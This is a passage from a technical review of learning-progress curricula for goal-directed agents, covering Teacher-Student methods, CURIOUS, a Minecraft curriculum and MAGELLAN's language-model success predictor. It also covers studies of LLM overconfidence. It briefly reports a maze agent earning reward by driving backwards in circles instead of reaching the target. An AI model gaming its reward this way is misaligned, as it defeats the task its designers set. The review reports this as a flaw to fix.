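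Under the first three rules, the teacher either picks the task with the largest $|Q|$ most of the time and sometimes picks at random, or draws tasks with probabilities that rise with $|Q|$. These rules average before taking the absolute value, so much of the noise cancels, as in SAGG-RIAC. The Sampling rule takes the absolute value of single changes, so an erratic score can look like progress.

The rules also differ in how they treat tasks the student has not practiced recently. The Online rule counts the whole change in score since the student last saw the task, so a gain from transfer is counted all at once. The Window rule records the time of each score and estimates the gain per training step, so a slow change over a long absence counts for less.

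Matiisen and colleagues also tried the kind of bandit algorithms Lopes and Oudeyer had used, but these did not perform well. Such algorithms have worst-case guarantees because they assume nothing about how rewards change, whereas learning progress usually changes smoothly.

"Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning" first tested its rules by training a recurrent neural network to add decimal numbers of up to nine digits, where each task set the maximum length of the numbers. The measure was the number of training steps needed to reach 99% accuracy, over three runs. The rules that used the absolute value of learning progress beat both uniform sampling and the best hand-made curriculum. In a second version, where the two numbers could have different lengths, uniform sampling was competitive and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat. Taking the absolute value helped almost every rule. The Window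 rule did best on the first version and the Naive rule on the second, while the Sampling rule did well on both and had the fewest settings to tune.

In these addition experiments, the teacher retested the network on every task after each training step instead of relying on running records. Each step used 40,960 training examples, and each test used 4,096 fresh ones. Retesting this often is practical here because checking a sum takes a small fraction of the work of running an episode.

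In the second test, which used a full running record, an agent had to find a target in Minecraft mazes. The five-step curriculum went from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. Matiisen and colleagues used only the Window rule, because the other rules need score changes that are awkward to compute when ten copies of the game run in parallel. An agent trained only on the hardest maze made no progress, and one trained on a uniform mix improved slowly. The agent trained by the teacher learned about ten times faster than the one trained on the uniform mix, and did about as well as one trained on a hand-tuned curriculum.

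This evidence is weaker than it looks because the curves show how fast the method learns when it works, but not how often it fails. In the one-room maze, the agent could earn almost as much reward by driving backwards in circles as by reaching the target. A penalty for reversing fixed this in most cases, but the researchers still discarded some failed runs, and each curve uses three successful runs.

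*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) later questioned relying on learning progress. Its algorithm adds an estimate of how far the student has mastered each task, and it clearly beat two of the best Teacher-Student versions on decimal addition with every progress estimator the researchers tried. On a curriculum of obstructed mazes, an agent trained with an improved Teacher-Student algorithm never earned a positive reward on any task, so the teacher had no progress to use in choosing tasks.

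### Groups: CURIOUS

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) groups the goals of a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table. Each group, called a module, is a type of goal with its own reward test. The four basic modules are reaching a point, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, lifting a cube to a point in the air, and stacking one cube on the other. Each contains infinitely many goals, one for every target position. A single network handles all the modules and takes a label for the current one as an input.

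CURIOUS estimates the agent's competence on each module from test episodes, which make up 10% of all episodes. In a test, the agent attempts a random goal from a random module without the random actions it normally adds for exploration. Its competence on a module is its success rate over the last $l$ tests of that module, and its learning progress is its current competence minus its competence $l$ tests earlier. The agent then picks a module by the ALP sampling rule given earlier and draws a goal uniformly from it.

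If a fixed 10% of episodes are tests, each module is tested less often as the number of modules grows. With four modules, each is tested once every 40 episodes on average, and with eleven, once every 110. The estimates are therefore older when there are more modules, a delay that Colas and colleagues acknowledge.

ALP also determines which stored experience the network trains on. If a module's probability is 60%, then 60% of each training batch comes from episodes in which something relevant to that module changed, such as the cube's position. The algorithm relabels this experience as if the agent had been pursuing a goal in that module.

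In a typical run, the arm learned to reach, then push, then lift, then stack. Around episode 80,000, it began to fail at lifting, which it had already mastered. The absolute learning progress (ALP) for lifting rose, so the agent went back to practising it.

Three experiments, each with ten runs per method, tested the parts of the system:

- **Sharing one network.** The agent learned the achievable modules in about 250,000 episodes with one network, compared with about 450,000 when each module had its own and the networks only shared data. This suggests a good deal of transfer between modules, which the separate competence records assume away.
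- **Distracting modules.** Colas and colleagues added zero, four or seven modules that asked the arm to push cubes that were out of reach and moved at random. An agent that chooses modules uniformly spends half its practice on impossible goals with four distractors, and 64% with seven. The lead of CURIOUS over uniform choice grew with the number of distractors.
- **A sensor fault.** After 237,500 episodes, the researchers shifted the arm's perception of the second cube, which ruined one module in four. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for uniform choice ($p < 10^{-4}$).

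The sensor result is good evidence for using absolute progress, since the only signal was a fall in competence. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the goal sampler. The uniform agent ignored progress when choosing both its goals and the stored experience it replayed, so the recovery may be due as much to replay as to practice.

Colas and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Veeriah and colleagues that measured progress by errors in the value estimates. Choosing goals by this measure worked no better than choosing them at random. TEACH also relies on value estimates, so this result is a reason for caution about it.

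Akakzia and colleagues (2021) kept the groups but scored them by the variant described earlier, $(1 - \text{success rate}) \times \text{ALP}$.

### Retesting: the Minecraft curriculum

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) worked at a much larger scale in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*. Their agent sees Minecraft as a player does and has five minutes of game time, or 1,500 steps, to obtain a named item. The list has 107 items, from dirt to diamond tools, and many require obtaining other items first. Gaven and colleagues classify the method as retesting. Kanitscheider and colleagues use 200 trials per item to illustrate measurement noise. At that number, one round over the whole list would take up to 32 million steps.

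Like the critics of success-rate sampling covered earlier, they worry about goals whose success rate is limited by chance. Their example is jungle planks. The agent can collect them only if it starts in a jungle, which happens perhaps 20% of the time.

Measuring progress instead brings back the trade-off between noise and delay, and a short calculation gives the best interval $\Delta t$ between two success rates. If each rate comes from $n$ attempts and the true success curve $p(t)$ bends at rate $p''$, the expected squared error of the estimated slope is roughly

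$$\left(\frac{p''\,\Delta t}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2p(1-p)}{n\,\Delta t^2}.$$

The first term is the error from the curve's bend and the second is the error from noise. Their sum is smallest at $\Delta t = \left(8p(1-p)/(n\,p''^2)\right)^{1/4}$. Since $p$ and $p''$ differ between goals, no single interval suits every goal. Because of the fourth root, halving the best interval takes sixteen times as many attempts.

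Kanitscheider and colleagues use all the past measurements instead of two snapshots. For each goal they keep a fast average of the measured success rate $m$ and a slow average of the fast one:

$$p_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{fast}}, \qquad p_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow \alpha\, p_{\text{fast}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{slow}}.$$

Learning progress is $p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}}$. If the success rate rises steadily by $s$ per update, this difference settles at $s(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so it is proportional to the speed of learning. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a gain of one percentage point per update, it settles at 0.09. The difference also lags behind changes in the success rate. With the same $\alpha$, if the success rate jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, the difference peaks at about 0.17 nine or ten updates later, when the agent is no longer improving.

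To favour new skills, they pass both averages through a function that stretches differences at low success rates before subtracting. With a square root, for example, a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 becomes 0.12, while a rise from 0.91 to 0.95 becomes 0.02. A goal without progress still scores zero, so jungle planks drop out once the agent has learned to collect them. The stretching also offsets the lag, because a goal's success rate is lowest when the agent is just starting to learn it. The sampler then gives 90% of practice to roughly the top 20% of goals.

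The agent also needed help with exploration. When its goal was an item it had never obtained, it didn't know which of its skills were relevant, and it earned the goal reward only if it got that item by chance while the goal was active. The researchers therefore added a bonus for collecting any item on the list, which halves with each further copy of that item. A fixed bonus distracts the agent with easy items, so a dynamic version rewards only items whose success rate is below 10%.

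They counted an item as discovered if the agent obtained it on request more than 5% of the time:

| Goal sampler | Exploration bonus | Items discovered (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 17 |
| Uniform | Fixed | 43 |
| Uniform | Dynamic | about 70 |
| Progress, increases only | Dynamic | 79, with repeated collapses |
| Progress, increases and decreases | Dynamic | 82 |

Most of the gain came from the bonus, which took uniform sampling from 17 items to about 70. The progress curriculum added about 12 more, which were among the hardest to get and included half of the golden items and a few diamond ones. Kanitscheider and colleagues didn't run the curriculum without the bonus, so its effect alone is unknown. Each result comes from a single run, because a run took 21 days on 32 GPUs, though they report little variation between runs. They published the study as "partial work", without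 comparisons to other curriculum methods.

The collapses are the study's clearest evidence for tracking decreases. Suppose the agent gets slightly better at finding saplings. A sampler that tracks only increases then sends it to the surface more often, where it improves on other items too, so the sampler sends it there even more. Meanwhile it forgets how to mine. Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the count of discovered items drops sharply. After 1,000 to 2,000 training updates, progress on underground items becomes visible again and the count recovers quickly, so the network had evidently kept much of the skill. When the sampler also tracked decreases, occasional practice on old items was enough to prevent the cycle.

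Even retesting doesn't measure competence in isolation here, because the agent starts each new goal in the same world with the items it already has. Its success therefore depends on which goals were sampled earlier. Kanitscheider and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an agent that often has to fetch iron is more likely to have iron when the next goal needs it.

### When competence depends on a partner

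With more than one learner, an agent's success rate can change even when its own skill doesn't. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues (2022), in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*, placed two agents in a simulated room with six landmarks. An agent can achieve six of the 21 goals alone, because each involves only one landmark. The other 15 involve two landmarks at once and require both agents. Each agent picks its own goal without seeing its partner's.

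In one experiment, two agents chose goals by absolute learning progress, using the CURIOUS formula, instead of uniformly. Self-tests would have required the agents to coordinate, so progress was estimated from running records of training episodes. The agents performed no better than when each chose goals uniformly and independently. The estimates for one-landmark goals looked much like those of a single agent, but those for two-landmark goals were too noisy to converge. Both agents chose goals almost at random and did not shift from easy goals to cooperative ones.

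Much of this happens because the two agents' goals often don't overlap. For any two-landmark goal, 10 of the partner's 21 possible goals share no landmark with it. If both agents choose uniformly, even a perfectly skilled agent has no useful partner in nearly half of its attempts at such a goal. An agent's success record doesn't distinguish these failures from its own mistakes. Its success rate would also rise if the partner picked overlapping goals more often, and an ALP sampler would count that as learning.

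Better estimates alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Nisioti and colleagues showed each agent both goals. The agents learned to recognise incompatible pairs but performed no better, which suggests that the main problem is the wasted episodes themselves. Making the agents pursue the same goal raised the average test reward over 20 runs from 0.83 to 0.92. Letting one agent send a message before each episode, from which the other chose its goal, raised it to 0.91. The agents learned what the messages meant as they trained.

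### Estimators in recent systems

Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, CURIOUS and the Minecraft curriculum date from 2017 to 2021, but their estimators are still in use. OMNI, which a later section covers, adds a language-model filter to the Minecraft estimator. In 2026 Pappalardo and colleagues used running records for 256 goals in the survival game Craftax. Their estimator, which closely resembles the Window rule, fits a straight line to a goal's success rates over at most the last 12 rounds of training and takes the slope. They mention the alternative of refreshing every goal's estimate in each round, which would require additional evaluation.

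The sampler draws 64 goals per round, so at least three quarters of the list gets no new result and keeps its old estimate. Each record also starts with a placeholder success rate of zero. If the agent can already achieve a goal, its success rate therefore appears to rise after the first result, and the goal gets early practice that it may not need.

Gaven and colleagues name one recent method, by Kumar and colleagues (2024), that predicts future progress with a Bayesian model instead of using past progress as a proxy. It still relies on groups of goals that experts define. Gaven and colleagues compare their own method, MAGELLAN, with baselines that use retesting, running records and groups. MAGELLAN shares results between related goals without anyone having to group them.

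## How MAGELLAN predicts success and progress with a language model

MAGELLAN trains a neural network that reads a goal as text and outputs the probability that the agent will achieve it, whereas retesting, running records and hand-made groups all store success rates for goals or groups of goals. The same weights produce the predictions for all goals, so training on an attempt at "grow carrot" also changes the prediction for "grow tomato". Gaven and colleagues, who presented the method at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, call it "metacognitive", a psychologists' term for monitoring one's own knowledge and abilities.

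### The agent underneath

The agent that attempts the goals is itself a language model, Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. At each step it receives a short prompt that lists the goal, the objects in the scene, the object it is standing on and the things it is carrying. It doesn't compose an action word by word. For every action the environment allows, such as "Go to water", the program adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the action's tokens (words or pieces of words) as a continuation of the prompt. It then turns these totals into a policy:

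$$\pi(a \mid o, g) = \frac{e^{\ell(a \mid o, g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\ell(a' \mid o, g)}},$$

where $o$ is the observation, $g$ the goal and $\ell(a \mid o, g)$ the total log-probability of action $a$.

The training method comes from *SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by much the same team. It adapted soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to language models. Soft actor-critic trains the policy together with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow each action, and adds a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. Unlike the team's previous method, it is off-policy, so the agent can learn from old episodes and from hindsight relabelling, which is useful for autotelic agents because they fail often.

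An untrained critic's first estimates are random and could damage what the pretrained language model already does well, so MAGELLAN's set-up trains only the critic for the first ten updates. In a text world with 8,470 tasks, the *SAC-GLAM* agent achieved more within 400,000 steps than the older method, over four seeds. It needed more computing time, but relabelling removed the difference.

MAGELLAN uses a separate predictor to estimate the probability that a whole episode ends in success, which is a simpler target than the critic's. The critic estimates something close to this probability, but its estimates shrink by 1% for every step until the reward, include the bonus for varied actions, and apply to one action at a time.

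### From a sentence to a probability

The predictor receives the same prompt that the agent receives at the start of an episode, such as the goal "Grow lion" in a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby lion and a baby cow. The language model computes a list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and MAGELLAN takes the last token's list from the final layer. A small network with one layer of 128 units converts that list into the predicted success probability, $C_\theta(g)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the trainable weights.

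Gaven and colleagues freeze the language model and train LoRA adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to the model's large weight matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, a rank-8 adapter has one 1,000 by 8 matrix and one 8 by 1,000 matrix, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The policy and its critic share one set of adapters, and the predictor has its own set on the same frozen model.

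Using separate adapters makes sense because choosing actions and predicting success need different information. "Grow carrot" and "grow lion" both begin with fetching water, so a policy can treat them alike at the first step, but the agent's chance of success may be 0.9 on one and zero on the other. With shared adapters, every policy update would also shift the predictions, even if the agent's competence had not changed. In the MAGELLAN experiments, agents with separate adapters learned more kinds of goal than agents with shared ones (next section).

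The separation also means that the predictor has no access to the policy's weights. Both start from the same language model, but the predictor then learns about the agent only from the outcomes of attempts.

### Training on recent outcomes

After each episode, MAGELLAN stores the goal and the outcome, $r = 1$ for success or $r = 0$ for failure, in a buffer of the last 5,000 episodes. After every 32 policy updates, it draws a batch of 256 stored outcomes and adjusts the predictor to reduce the binary cross-entropy,

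$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(g,r)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\, r \ln C_\theta(g) + (1-r)\ln\left(1 - C_\theta(g)\right)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the buffer. For a success only the first term counts, and for a failure only the second. Suppose the predictor gives a goal a probability of 0.2. A success then costs $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ and a failure only $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$, since the failure was expected. If the agent succeeds in three of ten attempts, the average loss is $0.3 \times 1.61 + 0.7 \times 0.22 = 0.64$. A prediction of 0.3 would have brought it down to 0.61, which is the minimum, and a prediction of 0.5 would have raised it to 0.69. The loss is always lowest when the prediction equals the success rate, so yes/no outcomes are enough to teach the network probabilities.

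A simplified version of the network shows how one attempt spreads to other goals. Suppose the last step is a weighted sum of the representation $h$, squashed into a probability by the logistic function. After one training step on goal $a$, the unsquashed prediction for another goal $b$ changes by

$$\Delta z_b = \eta\,(r - C_a)\; h_a \cdot h_b,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $h_a \cdot h_b$ measures how much the two representations overlap. If both goals started at 0.2 and the agent succeeds at $a$, a step that lifts $a$ to 0.27 lifts a goal with 80% of the overlap to 0.26, and leaves a goal with no overlap at 0.2. In MAGELLAN the adapters change as well, so training also alters which goals overlap.

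The predictor needs this sharing because 5,000 outcomes can cover at most a fifth of a space of 25,000 goals. Its predictions for most goals are based entirely on attempts at other goals.

MAGELLAN samples recent outcomes more often. The chance of drawing an outcome is proportional to its position in the buffer, from 1 for the oldest to 5,000 for the newest, so the newer half supplies 75% of each batch on average. The average outcome in a batch is about 1,700 episodes old, compared with 2,500 if every outcome were equally likely. Gaven and colleagues include some older outcomes because the agent's performance fluctuates between updates, and a predictor trained only on the latest results would follow those fluctuations.

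### Progress from stored weights

To measure progress, MAGELLAN also needs the agent's past competence. It gets this by keeping old copies of the predictor. A second buffer stores the predictor's weights, meaning its adapters and its small network, after each of the last 100 updates. The estimate of absolute learning progress is then

$$\widehat{ALP}(g) = \left|C_{\theta_{\text{now}}}(g) - C_{\theta_{\text{oldest}}}(g)\right|.$$

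If the current weights predict a success probability of 0.6 for "grow tomato" and the oldest stored weights predict 0.2, the goal's absolute learning progress (ALP) is 0.4, even if the agent has never tried to grow a tomato. The stored copies are small because they all share the same frozen language model.

The calculation requires no extra episodes, but scoring 25,000 goals takes 50,000 passes through the language model, one per goal with each of the two sets of weights. The scores change only when the weights do, so the program needs to repeat the calculation only after a predictor update.

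One hundred updates, spaced 32 policy updates apart, make a window of 3,200 policy updates. If the policy updates once every 64 environment steps, as the published settings suggest, the window covers about 205,000 steps, or tens of thousands of episodes. MAGELLAN therefore compares competence over a much longer stretch of training than its 5,000 stored outcomes cover.

### Choosing the goal

The sampler applies the ALP rule from the section on learning progress to these estimates. Here $\varepsilon$, the share of goals it picks uniformly at random, falls from 1 to 0.2 during training.

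The slow start protects the agent from misleading ALP estimates early in training. Before training, the predictor gives every goal a success probability of about 0.5. Most goals are impossible, so its estimates for them fall towards zero as it learns. The oldest stored weights still predict 0.5, so these goals appear to have an ALP of almost 0.5, although the agent's ability hasn't changed. A sampler that used ALP from the first episode would spend most of its time on them. The error disappears after 100 updates, when the early weights leave the buffer. If the decay period of 320 in the settings counts predictor updates and $\varepsilon$ falls linearly, $\varepsilon$ is still 0.75 at that point.

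### Why not just ask the model?

One can also ask a language model directly how likely it is to succeed, which needs no training or buffers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the calibration and ranking of these estimates. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, tasks with a stated 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. Studies usually measure ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

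Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though Claude models showed some improvement.

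Their second experiment bears more directly on learning progress. The researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying a dollar for a success and charging a dollar for a failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and kept its earlier results in view. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models, earned more as they went on, but mainly because they declined more contracts, not because they got better at telling which ones they could do. A constant bias would cancel when the sampler subtracts one estimate from another, but estimates that barely respond to the model's own results can't measure progress.

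The problem persists in stronger models. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents inspect a software project and estimate their chances of fixing an issue before attempting it. One of the three models estimated 99% on average and solved 22% of the tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) let GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave the 87 valid ones an average chance of 62% and settled nine. Its ranking was still useful, since it settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. However, nine successes are too few to measure this precisely.

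*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models predicted their success better when asked how much effort a task would take than when asked how confident they were.

Training on outcomes improves a language model's predictions of its own success, as MAGELLAN's design assumes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that plays a text game about household tasks and states its confidence at every step. The training reward included $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ the outcome of the episode. On average, this reward is highest when the confidence equals the true probability of success, which is also where cross-entropy is lowest. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this drop came from the model learning to state low confidence in a game it usually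 loses, but it also got better at ranking likely successes above likely failures. Before training, in one test where the model always gave its most likely answer, it stated exactly 50% confidence on the first step of all 64 tasks.

The model got better at predicting which tasks the agent would fail, but in the household game it got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This hardly matters for goal sampling, because the sampler has to compare goals before any attempt begins.

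A third approach trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal activations before the model answers. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested probes on six models. On trivia questions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for the models' stated confidence. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that probes work less well when a model reasons at length before answering. As they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy on maths problems rose and the probe's AUROC fell. MAGELLAN avoids this problem for now because its agent picks actions without writing out its reasoning.

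The table collects the estimates made at the start of a task. The tasks differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Model | Source of the estimate | Tasks solved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | Asked | 35% | 0.62 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Asked | 27% | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | Asked | 22% | 0.53 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Asked | 10% | 0.71 |
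| Hathidara | Qwen2.5-7B | Asked, before training | 20% | 0.56 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Asked, after training | 19–20% | 0.64–0.70 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Probe | 87% | 0.78 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | Probe | 92% | 0.64 |

Gaven and colleagues didn't compare their predictor with a stated estimate, so the fairly strong case for training a predictor rests on these other studies. A stated estimate can be good enough to rank tasks once, but a sampler needs estimates that follow a changing policy over hundreds of thousands of episodes. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses the same design to train language models on maths problems, with a small model that reads each problem and predicts the current policy's success on it.

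### Where the mechanism can break

MAGELLAN's predictor outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty, so a guess can look the same as a prediction based on evidence. *ThinkPrior* (2026), a method for choosing training problems for language models, addresses the same ambiguity. An estimate near one half can mean that the model solves a problem about half the time, or that it hasn't been tested on that problem enough. *ThinkPrior* therefore tracks uncertainty as well, and starts from the measured success rates of another model. MAGELLAN has only its period of uniform sampling to replace early guesses with evidence.

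MAGELLAN never compares single outcomes, so it avoids much of the noise that affects ALP-GMM, and any error that both sets of weights make equally cancels in the subtraction. Random drift between them does not cancel, and the absolute value turns all of it into apparent progress. With 25,000 goals, even a tiny drift matters. Suppose predictions for the 20,000 impossible goals drift by 0.01 on average, while the roughly 30 carnivore goals, the hardest achievable ones, each have a real ALP of 0.5. The impossible goals then have a total ALP of 200 and the carnivore goals a total of 15, so the carnivore goals get only 7% of the practice that ALP directs. The sampler therefore works well only if predictions for impossible goals barely change. Cross-entropy helps because it pushes predictions for goals that always fail very close to zero, where they have little room to move.

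**Predictions lag behind the policy.** Outcomes in a training batch are on average 1,700 episodes old, and the predictor updates only once for every 32 policy updates. The long window adds a second delay. After the agent masters a goal, that goal's ALP stays high until the buffer no longer holds weights from before the agent learned it, so the agent keeps practising something it can already do. A shorter window would reduce the delay but make the estimate noisier, as with earlier estimators.

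**Similar prompts can describe achievable and impossible goals.** "Grow lion" is achievable with water, a carrot seed, a baby lion and a baby cow in the scene. Replacing the water with a bookshelf changes only one word of the prompt but makes the goal impossible. The predictor has to learn to distinguish such prompts. If it is too optimistic about an impossible goal, the agent tries the goal, fails, and so gathers evidence that corrects the prediction. Wrongly grouping an achievable goal with impossible ones is harder to correct, because both sets of weights predict almost zero success, the ALP is almost zero, and the agent rarely tries the goal. Gaven and colleagues found a few carnivore goals among the impossible ones in the predictor's representation even at the end of training.

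Evidence from other models also suggests that MAGELLAN's predictions may be less reliable for new kinds of goal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested classifiers that, like MAGELLAN's predictor, learn only from the text of a question and the model's results. The classifiers beat the probes for five of the six models on the trivia questions they trained on, but the probes did better for all six on questions about cities and famous people. Neither method did much better than chance on maths word problems. MAGELLAN may generalise better because, unlike those classifiers, it adjusts its text representation during training. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a language model's accuracy varies widely even between prediction tasks built from the same data set, so a task's subject is a poor guide to its difficulty.

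**Like the earlier estimators, MAGELLAN gives almost no ALP to a family of goals if every recorded attempt at it has failed.** With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, uniform sampling picks a carnivore goal only about once in 4,000 episodes, so the buffer of 5,000 outcomes typically holds one or two. Generalisation can help, because success with herbivores may raise the predictions for carnivores, and the resulting ALP leads the agent to try carnivore goals before it has succeeded at any. This works only if the text of the new goals resembles that of goals the agent has learned. Otherwise the agent has to find the family by chance through uniform sampling, and Gaven and colleagues attribute MAGELLAN's slower learning than a sampler with expert-made groups to this search.

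## What MAGELLAN's experiments found

With MAGELLAN's predictor, an attempt at one goal can change the competence estimates for others, so in principle the agent does not need many attempts at each goal. Gaven and colleagues tested this in four experiments, all in a text world called Little-Zoo. They measured how accurate the competence estimates are in goal spaces of different sizes, how much an agent learns when MAGELLAN chooses its goals, how well the predictor estimates competence on goals the agent has never tried, and what happens when every goal changes during training.

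### Little-Zoo

A goal in Little-Zoo is an instruction plus a starting scene, and the objects in the scene form a food chain. A seed becomes a plant when the agent brings it water. A baby herbivore grows up when the agent brings it a grown plant, and a baby carnivore when the agent brings it a grown herbivore. For "grow lion", the agent has to water the carrot seed, take the carrot to the baby cow, and take the grown cow to the baby lion. The easiest goals only require grasping an object. A goal is impossible if the scene lacks something the agent needs.

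Mistakes compound from one stage to the next, so an agent that completes each stage 80% of the time would grow a plant in 80% of attempts, a herbivore in 64% and a carnivore in 51%. Skills also build on each other, since every herbivore goal includes growing a plant.

The table shows how rare the hard goals are. The last two columns convert the shares into episode counts for a run of 500,000 episodes, the length of the main training experiment. The first of these columns assumes uniform sampling throughout, and the second counts only the 20% of episodes for which MAGELLAN's sampler keeps drawing goals uniformly until the end of training ($\varepsilon = 0.2$).

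| Category | Share of goals | Number out of 25,000 | Episodes, all uniform | Episodes, 20% uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 80% | 20,000 | 400,000 | 80,000 |
| Grasping | 16% | 4,000 | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| Plants | 3.2% | 800 | 16,000 | 3,200 |
| Herbivores | 0.7% | 175 | 3,500 | 700 |
| Carnivores | 0.1% | 25 | 500 | 100 |

Originally, 92% of goals were impossible. Gaven and colleagues cut that to 80% by removing some of them, because training was too slow. This raised the achievable share from 8% to 20%, so a uniform draw is two and a half times as likely to land on a goal the agent can learn. If the achievable categories kept their relative sizes, uniform sampling would have drawn about 40 carnivore goals from the original mix instead of 100.

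Little-Zoo also suits MAGELLAN because its difficulty levels follow word categories that a pretrained language model already represents to some extent (plants, plant-eaters, meat-eaters). The predictor therefore starts with a representation that roughly matches the structure it has to learn. A world where goals with similar names differed widely in difficulty would be a tougher test.

### What MAGELLAN competed against

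Besides uniform sampling, there were four baselines, all based on the absolute learning progress (ALP) estimators described two sections ago. Each baseline estimates ALP either by retesting the agent or from running records of its training attempts, and does so either for each goal separately or for whole groups of goals defined by an expert.

Retesting each goal separately is impractical in a space this large. Ten rounds of 50 attempts per goal would take 12.5 million extra episodes, 25 times as many as the training itself. If the agent instead retested by group, with the five categories as groups and 50 attempts per group, it could run a test round after every 1,000 training episodes and add only 125,000 episodes, a quarter as many as the training.

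Each goal's running record has a window of 100 attempts, but 500,000 episodes spread evenly over 25,000 goals give each goal only 20. Even a sampler given only the 5,000 achievable goals would only just fill their windows by the end of the run.

Goals the agent has not yet achieved fare even worse, because uniform sampling gives each of them only about four attempts in the whole run. If practice on other goals has raised the agent's competence on one of these goals to 10%, there is still a 66% chance that all four attempts fail and the goal's record shows no progress.

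Group records avoid this, and Little-Zoo's designers know the right groups because they wrote the rules. The expert-group baselines are therefore more useful as an estimate of the benefit of good prior knowledge than as methods for unfamiliar environments.

### Estimating competence in larger goal spaces

The estimation experiment compared the error in each method's competence estimates in spaces of 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 goals. MAGELLAN estimated competence more efficiently than per-goal records, without test episodes. The size of the space matters a great deal for per-goal records, since a fixed number of episodes allows a quarter as many attempts per goal at 100,000 goals as at 25,000. It matters less for MAGELLAN because the outcomes in its buffer remain informative about goals the agent hasn't tried, as long as the goals still come from the same few kinds.

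Gaven and colleagues did not run goal-by-goal retesting, and assumed that its estimates would have no error. This favors retesting, because a real test with 50 attempts would misjudge the competence of a half-learned goal by about 0.06 on average. The assumption doesn't undermine the comparison, since the objection to retesting is the number of extra attempts it needs.

The experiments calculate error against the agent's success rate on a whole group of goals, because measuring true competence on every goal would have taken as much computation as the retesting already ruled out. Suppose the agent has mastered half the carnivore goals and always fails at the other half. The group's success rate is 0.5, so a method that predicts 0.5 for every carnivore goal has an error of zero. A method that correctly predicts 1 for half the goals and 0 for the rest has an error of 0.5. The measure thus favours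 methods that use expert-defined groups, and doesn't capture MAGELLAN's ability to distinguish goals within a category, which those methods lack. The distortion is small if competence within each category is fairly uniform, as the food chain makes plausible, but it could be large while the agent is learning a category.

### Half a million episodes of training

In the main experiment, Gaven and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals, with eight seeds. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups whose agent passed 90% success in every category. The agent that used expert groups learned faster.

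Among the methods without expert groups, only MAGELLAN let the agent master the whole goal space. The abstract of the published version leaves out this qualification and presents MAGELLAN as the only method that did so. The training results support the claim that a learned predictor can replace most of what an expert would have to supply, with some loss of speed.

Gaven and colleagues attribute MAGELLAN's loss of this speed to its search for new kinds of goal, and the arithmetic supports their explanation. MAGELLAN spreads its uniform draws over individual goals, so carnivore goals get 0.1% of them, or about 100 episodes. The actual number is somewhat higher because $\varepsilon$ starts at 1, but the extra draws come early, when the agent is least likely to succeed. A sampler that spreads its uniform draws over five groups instead gives each group at least $0.2/5 = 4\%$ of all episodes. For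 carnivores that is at least 20,000 episodes, about 200 times as many as MAGELLAN's uniform draws give them.

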